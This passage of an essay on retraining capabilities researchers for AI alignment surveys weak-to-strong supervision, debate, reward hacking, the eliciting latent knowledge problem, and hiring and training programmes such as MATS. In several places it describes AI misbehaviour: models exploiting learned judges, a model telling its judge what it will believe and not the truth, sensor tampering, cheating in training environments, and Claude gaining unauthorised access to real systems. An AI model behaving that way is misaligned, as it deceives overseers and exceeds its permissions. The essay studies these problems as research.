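They first trained the small model on correct answers and recorded its accuracy. Then they had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do, which they called its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is how far the weakly supervised model gets from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling:

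- PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor at 60 percent accuracy, a student at 75 percent and a ceiling of 90 percent, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers would have a PGR of 1.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
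| 22 language benchmarks | About 25 percent with the weakest supervisor and strongest student; often above 50 percent for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised 25 percent to nearly 80 percent |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40 percent when the models were close in size | Using models of intermediate size as stepping stones |
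| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10 percent, and almost never above 20 percent | Extra training without labels, though the result stayed far below the ceiling |

No method worked consistently on all three tasks, and the results were worst on the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

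A capabilities researcher could run this experiment almost immediately. It needs no human participants, and the method that rewards confidence resembles one from semi-supervised learning, in which only some training examples have labels. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* also suggests borrowing from knowledge distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. This problem of weak supervision was the first on which Anthropic's AI agents outperformed human researchers.

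The harder adjustment is to stop using information that would be unavailable in the real problem. With a large gap between the models, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned its supervisor's mistakes. An engineer would normally keep the version that scored best on a validation set of correct answers. On the language tasks, this raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over the final version, but Burns and colleagues did not count it as a valid method, because nobody would have correct answers for a superhuman model's work. They said they had checked their own methods against correct answers many times during development, and had held out their largest model and about half the language tasks to limit the effect on their results.

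Newcomers also have to reverse an intuition from normal training, where a model that disagrees with its labels has more to learn. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, under idealised conditions, a strong student's error is no greater than its weak supervisor's error minus the disagreement between them. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The proof assumes that the student can represent the right answer, so it does not show that every kind of disagreement is beneficial.

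The PGR can be unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. In a test from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the supervisor solved 11.4 percent of 500 mathematics problems and the ceiling model solved 19.6 percent. A student's score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.6 points, a fifth of that gap, so chance alone could easily change the PGR by 0.2. Repeating the test on 5,000 problems gave similar accuracies and a slightly lower PGR. In a comparison from *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the supervisor scored 0.894 and the supposed ceiling scored 0.891. A student that scored 0.888, worse than both, would have had a PGR of 2, so the measure is invalid when the supervisor outscores the ceiling.

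Researchers still use the 2023 design, including in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), but they have not settled how results change as the gap between the weak and strong models grows. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reported larger improvements when the two models were close in size. If that holds generally, weak supervision helps less when the gap is large, which is when people would most need it. Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in chess but not in the language tasks. They also warned that human-level ability may be unusually easy to draw out of today's models because they were trained on a great deal of human work.

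### Experiments with human judges

Replacing people with small models makes experiments fast, but the two make different mistakes. Other oversight researchers try to help people judge answers. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person who could not have checked either answer without help decides between them.

To test whether debate helps judges, a researcher could have two copies of a model read a long document and argue over a question about it, while the judges see only the arguments. Suppose, as a hypothetical result, that the judges get 60 percent of questions right with no help and 75 percent after a debate. The improvement might come from reading any informed advice, so the researcher needs another group of judges who hear from a single model that argues for the wrong answer half the time. If this group also gets 75 percent right, having an opponent added nothing.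 The researcher also has to decide how long judges may take and how to pay them for accuracy, and check whether they can guess the answers from general knowledge.

Debate and related methods also need models that are capable enough. Christiano expected the methods to start producing interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but later said he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

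Some engineers from capabilities teams will have managed data contractors, and InstructGPT depended on that work as much as on the training. Ouyang and colleagues screened contractors for their ability to spot harmful answers, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They first asked contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required speculation about how somebody might use it, so they asked about specific features instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content. Contractors put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

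The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while a second group, whom the team had not screened, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. An engineer could easily misread these figures as evidence that screening made the data worse. Agreement is not a reliable measure of quality, because people can agree when they share a careless habit, such as preferring longer answers, and disagree when a question is difficult. An engineer moving into this work needs some training in experimental psychology or survey research, or a colleague who has it.

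### Models that exploit their judges

Models also exploit faults in their reward during training, and process supervision has not stopped this. *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that models trained directly on a step-by-step reward model can learn to exploit its quirks, raising their scores without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) traces this to the learned judge and proposes checking each step with a program instead. This could suit tasks whose steps have a precise form, but nobody can write a program to check whether advice is honest.

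Researchers usually detect the problem by comparing the reward with a trustworthy measure of performance. If the reward rises while real performance falls, the model is exploiting flaws in the reward. Christiano and colleagues used a related safeguard in 2017, collecting new human comparisons throughout training to correct the reward model as the agent found new ways to exploit it. Both methods require someone who can tell good work from bad.

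Without such a person, the results may look the same whether training has succeeded or failed. One model might give its best answer to every question, while another gives the answer it predicts the judge will believe. The two behave identically when the judge is right, but the second earns more reward when the judge is wrong. An oversight researcher has to anticipate this before running the experiment and include questions that would distinguish the two models, such as ones whose answers the researcher knows but the judge predictably gets wrong. Capabilities researchers need the most retraining in this part of oversight because they are used to benchmarks that come with answers. The work depends more on careful argument than on engineering.

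## Conceptual and theoretical alignment work

Oversight researchers look for test questions that distinguish an honest model from one that predicts what its judge will believe. Conceptual researchers ask whether any training method would reliably produce an honest model, and try to answer by argument before anyone builds it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out a well-known version of this problem.

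### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the security camera will show. The system then searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans would produce that footage by tampering with the camera or putting a fake diamond in the real one's place. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the footage. The problem is to train a second part, the reporter, to convey the information the predictor has.

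They treat this as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case in which it would fail. The builder's first proposal is to train the reporter on easy scenes, where people can be sure whether the diamond is still there, and hope that it also answers honestly about scenes too complicated for people to follow.

The breaker first assumes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones affect which. The people labelling the scenes also think in a Bayes net, but with different variables. Their net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag", while the predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space. An honest reporter would translate between the two by finding the diamond among those points and naming the matching location. A bad reporter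 would use only the footage and the plan to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

Suppose the training set has 10,000 questions and people answered all of them correctly. Both reporters score 10,000, so training does not clearly favour the honest one. If people got 50 answers wrong, the bad reporter copies the mistakes and still scores 10,000, while the honest one scores 9,950, so training favours the bad reporter.

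The builder has several more attempts:

| Builder's proposal | What it adds | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the results | The operator knows about tricks that observers miss | The reporter reasons like a person who has checked every trick people could think of, and misses one based on physics nobody knows |
| AI assistants speed up science so that people understand more | The labels cover tricks people could not previously have understood | Training a network may uncover some facts far more cheaply than science can, so human understanding still lags behind |
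| A search finds the model of the world that predicts best, and people adopt it | People's knowledge catches up with the predictor's | The best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people cannot use it to answer the question |

The central remaining difficulty is matching the concepts in an AI system's model of the world to those in a person's.

### The skills behind each move

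To propose a training method, the builder has to know what a network can learn from and roughly how much computing power the method needs. ARC wants methods that need only a little more than ordinary training. Someone from a capabilities team already knows this and won't have to write any code. In a small forum thread, *Which ML skills are useful for finding a new AIS research agenda?*, a software engineer who had spent 13 days on machine learning and mathematics asked what else to learn. One answer recommended probabilistic graphical models, which include Bayes nets, although leading AI systems no longer use them directly.

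Constructing the breaker's test case requires skills closer to mathematics. The case has to be simple enough to reason about but still contain the difficulty. Real networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but a method that should always work has to work in the simple case too.

Finding the bad reporter is more like computer security. The breaker has to find a behaviour that passes every training example for the wrong reason, and argue that the model understands the question, knows the right answer and still gives an unambiguously wrong one. The two sides then argue about whether the case is plausible. They rarely make their arguments fully precise, much as mathematicians leave a proof informal when they are confident they could formalise it, and it takes judgement to know when that confidence is justified.

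A capabilities researcher would probably want to train the reporter and measure how often it lies. ARC instead rejects a method after finding one plausible way it could fail, even an unlikely one. It fears that methods that work on today's systems will fail once AI can outsmart people, when there may be too little time left to find new ones. The game is also fast, because an objection can rule out an idea without a training run. This partly addresses the problem of slow feedback, but the feedback comes only from other people, and there is no benchmark for catching mistakes that both sides miss.

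In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected to make significant progress within a year, either towards solving the problem or towards understanding clearly why it was hard, though the latter is difficult to distinguish from being stuck.

### The case against buying talent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that talented outsiders would do this work well. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that nobody can pay proven geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. His argument has four premises:

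- These people proved themselves in fields where results quickly show who is right, and they may do worse without that feedback.
- They chose fields where others would recognise their ability, even if people needed it more elsewhere.
- The ability that alignment requires is rare, so most members of any group lack it.
- Neither the newcomers nor their funders can tell good alignment work from bad.

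The last premise matters most, because funders who can't recognise good work may keep the wrong people. If they could recognise it, they could hire a hundred people and keep the three who did well, and the other premises would only make the search more expensive.

Yudkowsky thinks the missing ability is noticing fatal problems without someone else pointing them out, and he says he does not know how to teach it. He concedes that very talented people have better odds than someone chosen at random, especially if they are in their twenties, genuinely interested and well read. He has somewhat more hope for a system that separates large rewards for people who have already produced good work from advances to people who might produce it later. Both need a competent judge, though finished work may be easier to assess than a person's promise. He also writes that in a world likely to survive, half the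 people entering string theory would have gone into alignment and made real progress. He therefore seems to object to hiring people for their reputations rather than to hiring physicists.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, has a similar worry about feedback but is more hopeful about physicists. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that most safety researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that matter for survival. In his example, Alice spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, produces something small but tangible, and stays because he and his funders can see progress.

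This selection could shape the field even if everyone were equally capable. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second leave. After two years, four people are working on hard problems and 64 on easy ones.

Wentworth also thinks that when individual researchers glimpse the hard part of a problem and see no way to begin, they return to something easier and then find a reason for doing so. He blames recruitment through university clubs for bringing in people without enough technical background to do better. In his experience, physicists do see ways to begin. He thinks the work requires roughly the technical background of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He says that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, does not give comparable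 general skill.

Wentworth explained in a reply to a comment on the essay that he valued physicists mainly for their large stock of applied mathematics, which they draw on when a new problem resembles one they know. He is claiming that skill does transfer, but more from physics than from machine learning. His main evidence is the physicists at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. They chose to attend, so they are weak evidence about physicists in general. A later reviewer accused him of getting checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people at MATS.

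Another commenter doubted that physics was the right background and stressed a willingness to stay confused for years, as Darwin and Einstein did. A reply pointed out that if good work can go years without visible results, funders have no obvious way to decide whom to support.

### Contact with real models

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people drift towards tractable research, that many alignment projects miss the key difficulties, and that the highest-level questions will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

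Christiano argues that researchers can learn from experiments before the first attempt that really matters. They can build small models of alignment failures, work toward interpretability standards that nobody yet meets, and study open theoretical questions. He adds that in almost every area of research, checking a result is much easier than producing it. If that holds for alignment theory, Yudkowsky's fourth premise is too strong. But Christiano's own diamond example concerns something people cannot check, and a plan from a superhuman AI is presumably much harder to check than a colleague's paper.

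Theorists can get good feedback without experiments. Christiano points out that a mathematician can develop excellent intuition entirely from formal proofs. Conceptual alignment work gives less reliable feedback than proofs do because much of it involves choosing the right definitions and assumptions. Christiano also thinks that MIRI's failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable. Very few people had tried, and he doubts that MIRI could make much progress on most problems that established fields routinely solve.

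Some critics favor more experimental work than Christiano does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, calls ARC's later theoretical work an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". He expects alignment to advance the way deep learning did, through experiments, hacks and intuition. A commenter on Wentworth's essay quoted Connor Leahy's related view that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality.

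Leo Gao compared Wentworth's complaint with earlier scepticism about neural networks. Specialists in language and vision used to insist that the networks only matched surface patterns and made no progress on real intelligence. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and the scaling laws paper went almost unnoticed, but this work, which had seemed to avoid the hard problem, turned out to be progress on it.

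The comparison partly supports the sceptics, since it shows experts failing to recognise important work. But capabilities researchers eventually had models whose performance settled the argument, and nobody knows whether alignment researchers will get equally clear evidence in time. Wentworth replied that the most popular alignment work is still the wrong work, except for interpretability. He thought interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as he expected. That is a large concession, because much interpretability work uses skills familiar to capabilities researchers.

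Engineers can also start working on conceptual problems through experiments. EleutherAI, a research group known for training open language models, studies ARC's problem in real deep learning models in a project called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An engineer can contribute to this project much sooner than to ARC's game, but experiments on today's models can't show that a method works in every case. Wentworth would suspect that the engineer is solving an easier problem.

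### Execution first, strategy later

The same disagreement affects whom MATS trains. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), Ryan Kidd, who co-runs MATS, argues that the field can grow without lowering the quality of its research, because most smart people work on something else. This assumes that their ability would transfer to safety research.

In the discussion that followed, a critic who hires for Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, told Kidd that the typical MATS fellow was getting worse. The critic claimed that half of the fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival by the time they finished the programme. Kidd replied that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently risen.

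The critic suspected that ratings were rising because more mentors wanted little beyond machine learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct. He said more and more mentors cared mainly about research execution and not about knowledge of safety strategy, which he considered "a feature, not a bug". He added that most of the technical mentors the critic admired seemed to think people could learn strategy and research taste on the job. The critic agreed that they often could, but was very pessimistic about recruiting people who did not care deeply about the danger.

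Neither the critic nor Kidd had evidence that could settle this. The critic's "half" is an impression. A fellow who attended two cohorts two years apart thought most people in the later one were very concerned about the danger, though some had apparently never considered it. Kidd's measures mostly record how well MATS supplied what mentors asked for, and fellows' scores on MATS's coding test were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings.

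Another mentor said that even if a mentor wants fellows to spend their time thinking, the fellows' careers benefit more from a project with visible results, which fits Wentworth's account. This mentor had spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety and produced only some blog posts. They had started selecting fellows who would be happy to do the same. Kidd thought mentors might come to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over execution.

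### Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists

Mathematical skill is directly useful in theoretical work, but choosing what to prove takes a different skill. For a 2026 project on agent foundations, MATS told applicants that their fit was roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Taken literally, this formula gives 25 to someone who scores 5 out of 10 on both skills, and 9 to someone who scores 9 on one and 1 on the other. According to the project description, a philosopher with almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, and a mathematician with no philosophy might not see which theorems are worth proving. ARC also wanted strong mathematicians that year.

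The UK government is recruiting theorists on a larger scale. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) announced a fund of more than £15 million. Awards typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* groups research questions by discipline and suggests that readers go straight to their own. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists information theory and cryptography first, as the most theoretical area, followed by computational complexity theory.

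Geoffrey Irving advertised the UK AI Security Institute's alignment conference to users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), he wrote that a core aim was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification working on safety, including people new to it. A reader asked why he wanted complexity theorists.

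One reason is that they study how a weak checker can test the claims of someone more capable. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The holder hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the friend has to guess, and has about one chance in 1,000 of being right ten times in a row. Few machine learning engineers have practised designing tests like this. The test works because the holder knows whether they swapped the balls, but in ARC's hardest cases people have no such fact to check against.

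The institute writes questions in each discipline's own terms, and so does much of the work that Yudkowsky thinks outsiders can't do. A cryptographer who answers one of them needs mathematical skill and some new background, but not the judgement to decide which problems matter. But a badly chosen question could lead to a correct theorem that helps nobody. This arrangement may still be a better use of outside talent than hiring outsiders to set the agenda, especially since employers told MATS in 2024 that they could hardly ever hire a connector from outside the field.

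Clear cases of capabilities researchers becoming alignment theorists are hard to find. The nearest well-documented case is Christiano. Filan (2021) says in an interview that Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, went to OpenAI to research alignment, and later ran its language model alignment team before working at ARC. He did many of the same tasks as a capabilities researcher, but his aim was alignment and he was already a theorist. His career therefore suggests that practical work on models is compatible with good theory, but it isn't evidence that such work can replace theoretical training.

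Irving is a weaker example. Seven years after he started OpenAI's larger RLHF team, he was recruiting complexity theorists. This shows that he was promoting a different kind of work, but not how much theory he had to learn.

Some physicists would like to move into alignment but don't know how. A doctoral student in field theory, commenting on Wentworth's essay, offered to be an "underpaid gopher" for someone with theoretical ambitions. The student's only lead was to apply to MATS, but they feared it would steer them towards the easy problems Wentworth had criticised.

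### What would settle the argument

The four main positions make different predictions about newcomers:

| Position | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Proven outsiders rarely do important alignment work, however well funders pay them | Several people hired for success elsewhere find serious new problems or solutions |
| Wentworth | People with broad applied mathematics make progress on hard problems more often than those trained in machine learning | The two groups persist and succeed at similar rates |
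| Christiano | Researchers can learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures | Years of experiments do little to improve anyone's theories |
| Kidd | People hired for execution can learn strategy and research taste on the job | After several years they still choose unimportant questions |

All four depend on someone's judgment of what is important. Yudkowsky's standard is the ability to write *AGI Ruin* from scratch, without prompting. Christiano replied that ARC's report on latent knowledge describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly 20 technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of the ten are different. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* considered *Risks from Learned Optimization* as another counterexample, but remembered it as "prompted" and guessed that Yudkowsky would see it as a publishable version of an existing idea. Now that the list is public,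 almost anyone who finds a similar problem could face the objection that they were prompted.

Wentworth's account is also hard to refute. He writes that someone who flinches from a hard problem can always find a rationalisation, so a researcher's reasons for choosing a different problem count for little. Being hard to test doesn't make Wentworth's or Yudkowsky's standard wrong, but if people in the field cannot recognise progress, both men need some other reason to trust their own judgement that there has been so little.

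In a fairer test, researchers from both sides would agree on criteria in advance. They could then judge work several years after it appeared, without knowing who wrote it or what the writer had studied. They might ask whether a proof or counterexample had survived criticism, whether other researchers had used it, and whether a predicted failure had appeared in real models. The record would have to include people who gave up as well as those who continued.

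The Alignment Project could provide some of these data, but probably not enough. Suppose 5 percent of grants to experienced alignment researchers led to something important, compared with 2 percent of grants to outsiders. Evaluators would need nearly 600 grants in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. £15 million pays for at most 300 grants in total at £50,000 each.

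Researchers could test one part of the skill much more cheaply by giving people from machine learning, mathematics, physics and alignment research the same unfamiliar training proposals, each with flaws that experts had already found, and counting how many each person identified in a day. With 30 people in each group, the test would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations between any two groups. It would measure how well newcomers play the breaker, but not whether they can find a problem nobody has noticed, which is the ability Yudkowsky cares about most.

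## Moving from capabilities into safety research

Estimates of how long it takes to move into safety research range from no time to about a year. They differ mainly because they cover people with different starting skills, and because only some include time spent looking for a job.

### Retraining times by starting point

The most detailed early estimate concerns software engineers. In 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), an engineer from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, said that some safety teams had jobs for software engineers with no machine learning experience, for example building the interfaces through which people gave feedback to a model. Anyone who could pass a Google software engineering interview might be ready to apply for these immediately. Other jobs required people who could implement and debug machine learning algorithms. Learning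 to do this would take at least 200 hours of focused work after the basics, by the guide's estimate, which is five weeks full time or about six months at eight hours a week.

The guide's main example is Daniel Ziegler, who in January 2018 was a strong software engineer with only basic knowledge of machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what he should study. On Amodei's advice, he and a housemate studied deep reinforcement learning full-time for about six weeks. They read 20 to 30 papers, spending about two hours reading and discussing each one. They spent much of the remaining time rebuilding well-known algorithms from the papers, which took two to ten days each. OpenAI then hired Ziegler as a machine learning engineer on the safety team.

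Ziegler had unusual advantages, since the head of the team he wanted to join had told him what to learn. His is also only one successful case, and nobody counted the people who studied as hard but got no offer.

Hardly any of this study was about safety. The guide advised learners to practise on established algorithms and leave safety for later. Most of the 200 hours therefore go toward becoming a machine learning engineer, which someone from a capabilities team has already done. 80,000 Hours added in February 2022 that newcomers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied.

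The guide's advice on job prospects is outdated. In 2018 its author expected ordinary research engineering jobs at AI companies to be more competitive than safety jobs. An engineer who entered the field more recently tells newcomers to allow about a year in total for study and job hunting, depending on their background. This advice is based on one person's experience and is meant for readers who may still need to learn Python and deep learning.

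| Starting point | Estimated time | Whose experience it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer, for a job without machine learning | None | The 2018 guide's reading of job advertisements |
| Software engineer, for a job with machine learning | At least 200 hours after the basics | People who had taken this route by 2018, including Ziegler |
| Newcomer who may still need to learn deep learning | About a year, including the job search | One engineer |
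| Machine learning engineer, for experimental safety work | Six months or more in some cases | Employers and others whom MATS interviewed in 2024 |
| Experienced machine learning researcher, for supervised interpretability experiments | One to three months | An inference from Neel Nanda's course and his fellows' first papers |

MATS's interviewees probably had a higher standard in mind, so the last two rows do not mean that engineers learn more slowly than researchers. Nobody has followed people from capabilities teams and recorded when each became productive.

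### The steps of a training programme

For its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS told applicants that the ideal candidate already knew as much about AI safety as an introductory course would teach and had done technical research at postgraduate level. Some mentors would accept engineering experience instead of research. MATS admitted 63 of its 429 applicants to the main programme.

Nanda's fellows began with a month of remote study that ended in a short research project. The month was also a selection test, as he accepted 30 people and chose ten of them to continue.

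Many learners then try to replicate a published result, as Ziegler did for most of his six weeks. Replication is good practice because a failure is much more likely to be the learner's own mistake, whereas a new experiment may also fail because the idea is wrong. Ziegler and his housemate tested each algorithm on an easy problem before trying a harder one. If it performed poorly, they looked for bugs and took measurements, such as how random the program's choices were, instead of just adjusting settings until the score rose. They worked on one algorithm until their version came close to OpenAI's, which required copying small details such as how OpenAI's code prepared its inputs.

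In the mentored project, fellows worked for ten weeks in Berkeley on a topic within their mentor's research. They wrote a research plan, which former fellows graded, and presented their results at the end. MATS gave many of them a research manager, who met with them regularly to help with goals, deadlines and problems within the team.

Ten weeks was rarely enough to finish a paper, so MATS offered a four-month extension with less mentor contact and accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. According to MATS, about three quarters of them published a paper, a blog post or code. Someone who completed the month of study, the project and the extension would have spent about seven months in training. A few months of job hunting would bring the total close to the engineer's estimate of a year.

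Few of these fellows were leaving capabilities research. Almost half were students, and only 21 percent expected they would otherwise have worked at a technology company outside alignment. The programme therefore offers more evidence about beginners than about experienced engineers.

Fellows in the extension seldom struggled with basic programming. They had more trouble with research methods and the details of machine learning code, and some wanted better material on organising experimental results and training language models with reinforcement learning. A capabilities engineer would already know much of this, so they would gain more from a mentor's knowledge of the subfield than from the technical training. They might also need less management. One experienced researcher in the winter programme told MATS that they had not needed a research manager to stay on track.

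### Self-assessed gains

At the end of the winter programme, fellows rated their improvement on ten-point scales. On average, they reported gains of 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in depth of technical skills, 1.35 in research taste and 1.25 in working out how research might reduce the risks from AI. This order is plausible, because people can learn facts about a field faster than they can develop judgement, though the gap between breadth and taste is only about half a point.

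These figures are weak evidence of learning because a point on the scale has no fixed meaning. A fellow might arrive rating their research taste a 6, learn from a good mentor that half their ideas were poor, and leave with much better taste but the same rating. Another might learn little, enjoy the ten weeks and report a gain of two points. Fellows clearly did enjoy the programme, since they rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.2 out of ten. Averaging many answers cancels out random errors, but not a bias that most fellows share. Research taste is particularly hard to assess in oneself, because a person with poor taste is less able to recognise it.

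MATS fellows gave inconsistent answers even about things they could count. At the start and end of the program, MATS asked them how many professionals in the field they could approach for advice. Some gave a lower number the second time, when they could not see their first answer. MATS thinks the most likely reason is that their judgement varied from day to day.

There was also no comparison group, so the reported gains include whatever the fellows would have learned without MATS. About a quarter of them would otherwise have researched alignment independently, without a mentor, and would presumably have learned something that way.

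Mentors' opinions are more useful, though they are predictions by people who had chosen the fellows themselves, and they do not measure improvement either. Mentors judged that, of 56 fellows, 77 percent could write a first-author paper for a leading conference and 41 percent could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company.

### Direct approaches to experienced researchers

Training programmes attract people who already want to work on safety, but two projects approached machine learning researchers who mostly had not asked for help changing fields.

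In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted work to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Gates recalled that the response rate was usually below 5 percent, and thought this skewed the sample toward friendly people with time to spare.

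Arkose, a nonprofit that Gates founded, offered calls to experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. On the calls, it explained the risks, discussed safety research close to the person's own work and suggested next steps. Arkose held 311 calls, including 179 that came from emails to authors at leading conferences. The response rate to these emails fell from 2.9 to 1.7 percent, partly because Arkose had contacted the most promising people first. At those rates, the 179 calls would have taken about 6,000 to 10,500 emails, assuming every reply led to a call.

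| | Gates's interviews | Arkose's calls |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted by email | At least 1,800 (estimate) | About 6,000 to 10,500 (estimate) |
| Conversations | 97 | 311 |
| Reported effect | 51 percent of those who answered a later survey said their beliefs had changed lastingly | 78 percent of the 52 percent who gave feedback said the call had speeded up their involvement in safety |
| Action some months later | 15 percent had done something new at work | Of 12 people who replied, five had applied for jobs and three had done new research |
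| People known to have moved into safety research | No published count | No published count |

The last row matters most. When a reader asked Arkose whether it had tracked career changes, it answered that privacy concerns made it hard to publish individual successes. The results it did publish are less impressive than the 78 percent suggests, because only about 41 percent of all the people it spoke to are known to have reported any acceleration. When Arkose had held 223 calls and received feedback on 115, the most common estimate of the acceleration was one to three months, and only three people reported a significant change of direction. The question about acceleration also assumes that a person would have become involved in safety eventually, which is doubtful for someone who has only just heard of the field.

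### Why experienced researchers did not move

Lack of technical skill cannot be the main explanation. People with papers at NeurIPS or ICML can usually run machine learning experiments, and many could presumably contribute to the experimental parts of safety research after some study.

Lack of interest was more important, but the response rates are a poor measure of it. Gates's email offered payment for an interview and did not mention AI safety, so people who ignored it were not rejecting safety research. The interviews are better evidence. Gates discussed alignment work with 55 of the 97 researchers, and 13 of them (24 percent) were potentially interested. The share among all 97 was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already dismissed the arguments. If none of the other 42 was interested, the share was 13 percent.

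Nearly all 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. The others either felt the problem was not theirs to solve, since they had different priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, and such examples are now much easier to find. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses several cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Researchers might show more interest if they were interviewed today.

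Gates concluded in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that researchers want projects close to what they already do. When asked about alignment work, many seemed to consider whether they could add a related project to their research, rather than whether they would change fields. Some thought alignment meant ethics. This suggests that a researcher who believes the move would waste their skills may misunderstand the work. A list of specific alignment problems in their subfield could help more than another argument about the dangers of AI.

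People's answers in the interviews did not predict their actions. None of those who later took a new action at work had told Gates that they were interested in alignment research. This group was small, about 12 people (15 percent of the 82 who answered the follow-up), and a new action could be much smaller than a change of field.

Arkose's experience suggests that people lack knowledge as well as interest. Arkose reported that 46 percent of the people it reached by email knew nothing about AI safety beforehand, and another 25 percent had heard only vague arguments. It also acknowledged that changing direction in mid-career is hard, and that it was asking a lot of people who had only recently learned about the risks.

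Those who were persuaded then had to find a position, and many of the jobs and grants that Arkose most wanted to recommend were already very competitive. Arkose thought experienced researchers were well placed to compete for them, but it did not publish how many succeeded. Arkose ran out of money and closed in 2025, although several funders had told it that it was close to meeting their standard.

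### Reassignments inside companies

A company can avoid most of these obstacles by moving its own staff. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, though Anthropic did not say how many.

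These moves were temporary and did not take people into alignment research. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Protecting a company's computers from attackers takes different knowledge from finding out whether a model is honest. The work on safeguards, such as programs that block dangerous uses of a model, is closer to safety research.

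Anthropic's work on its training environments in the same month was more directly connected to alignment. The company was creating reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them, and models were learning to cheat in some of them. It stopped changes to the environments for about a month and asked the people responsible for them to test and repair their own work. During this time Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. The people who built these environments could help with an alignment problem without changing jobs, because they knew the code better than anyone.

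Engineering skill did not remove the need for judgement. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. A reviewer who checks only whether a task runs properly could easily miss what a model learns to do from it.

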